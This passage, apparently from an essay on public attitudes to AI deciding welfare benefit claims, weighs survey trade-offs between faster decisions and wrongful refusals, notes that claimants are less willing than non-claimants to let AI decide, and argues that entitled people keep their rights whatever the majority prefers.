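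The British trade looks too generous to the machine. Someone who accepts an extra 5% risk of wrongful refusal to save one week is treating a wrongful refusal as no worse than 20 more weeks of waiting:

1 week / 0.05 = 20 weeks

British benefit appeals that ended in spring 2026 took 37 weeks on average, and many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. The American figure implies about 42 weeks. Participants may not have known how long appeals take, although telling some of the British participants that an appeal was possible made no difference to their choices.

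In both countries, people who claimed benefits were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness, even when Dong and colleagues paid the British participants for accurate guesses. Only about a fifth of the American sample claimed benefits, so its average mostly reflects the views of people who would not be affected by the mistakes.

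An agency can use surveys like these to choose between lawful options, such as a faster service and a more careful one, and to foresee when a system will lose public trust. But an entitled person keeps her right to her benefit, however many people think the system's advantages justify refusing her. If voters must share the risk of mistakes, as Dworkin requires, claimants' answers matter more than the national average, and a survey of citizens is a very poor guide to how many refugees a government may wrongly refuse.
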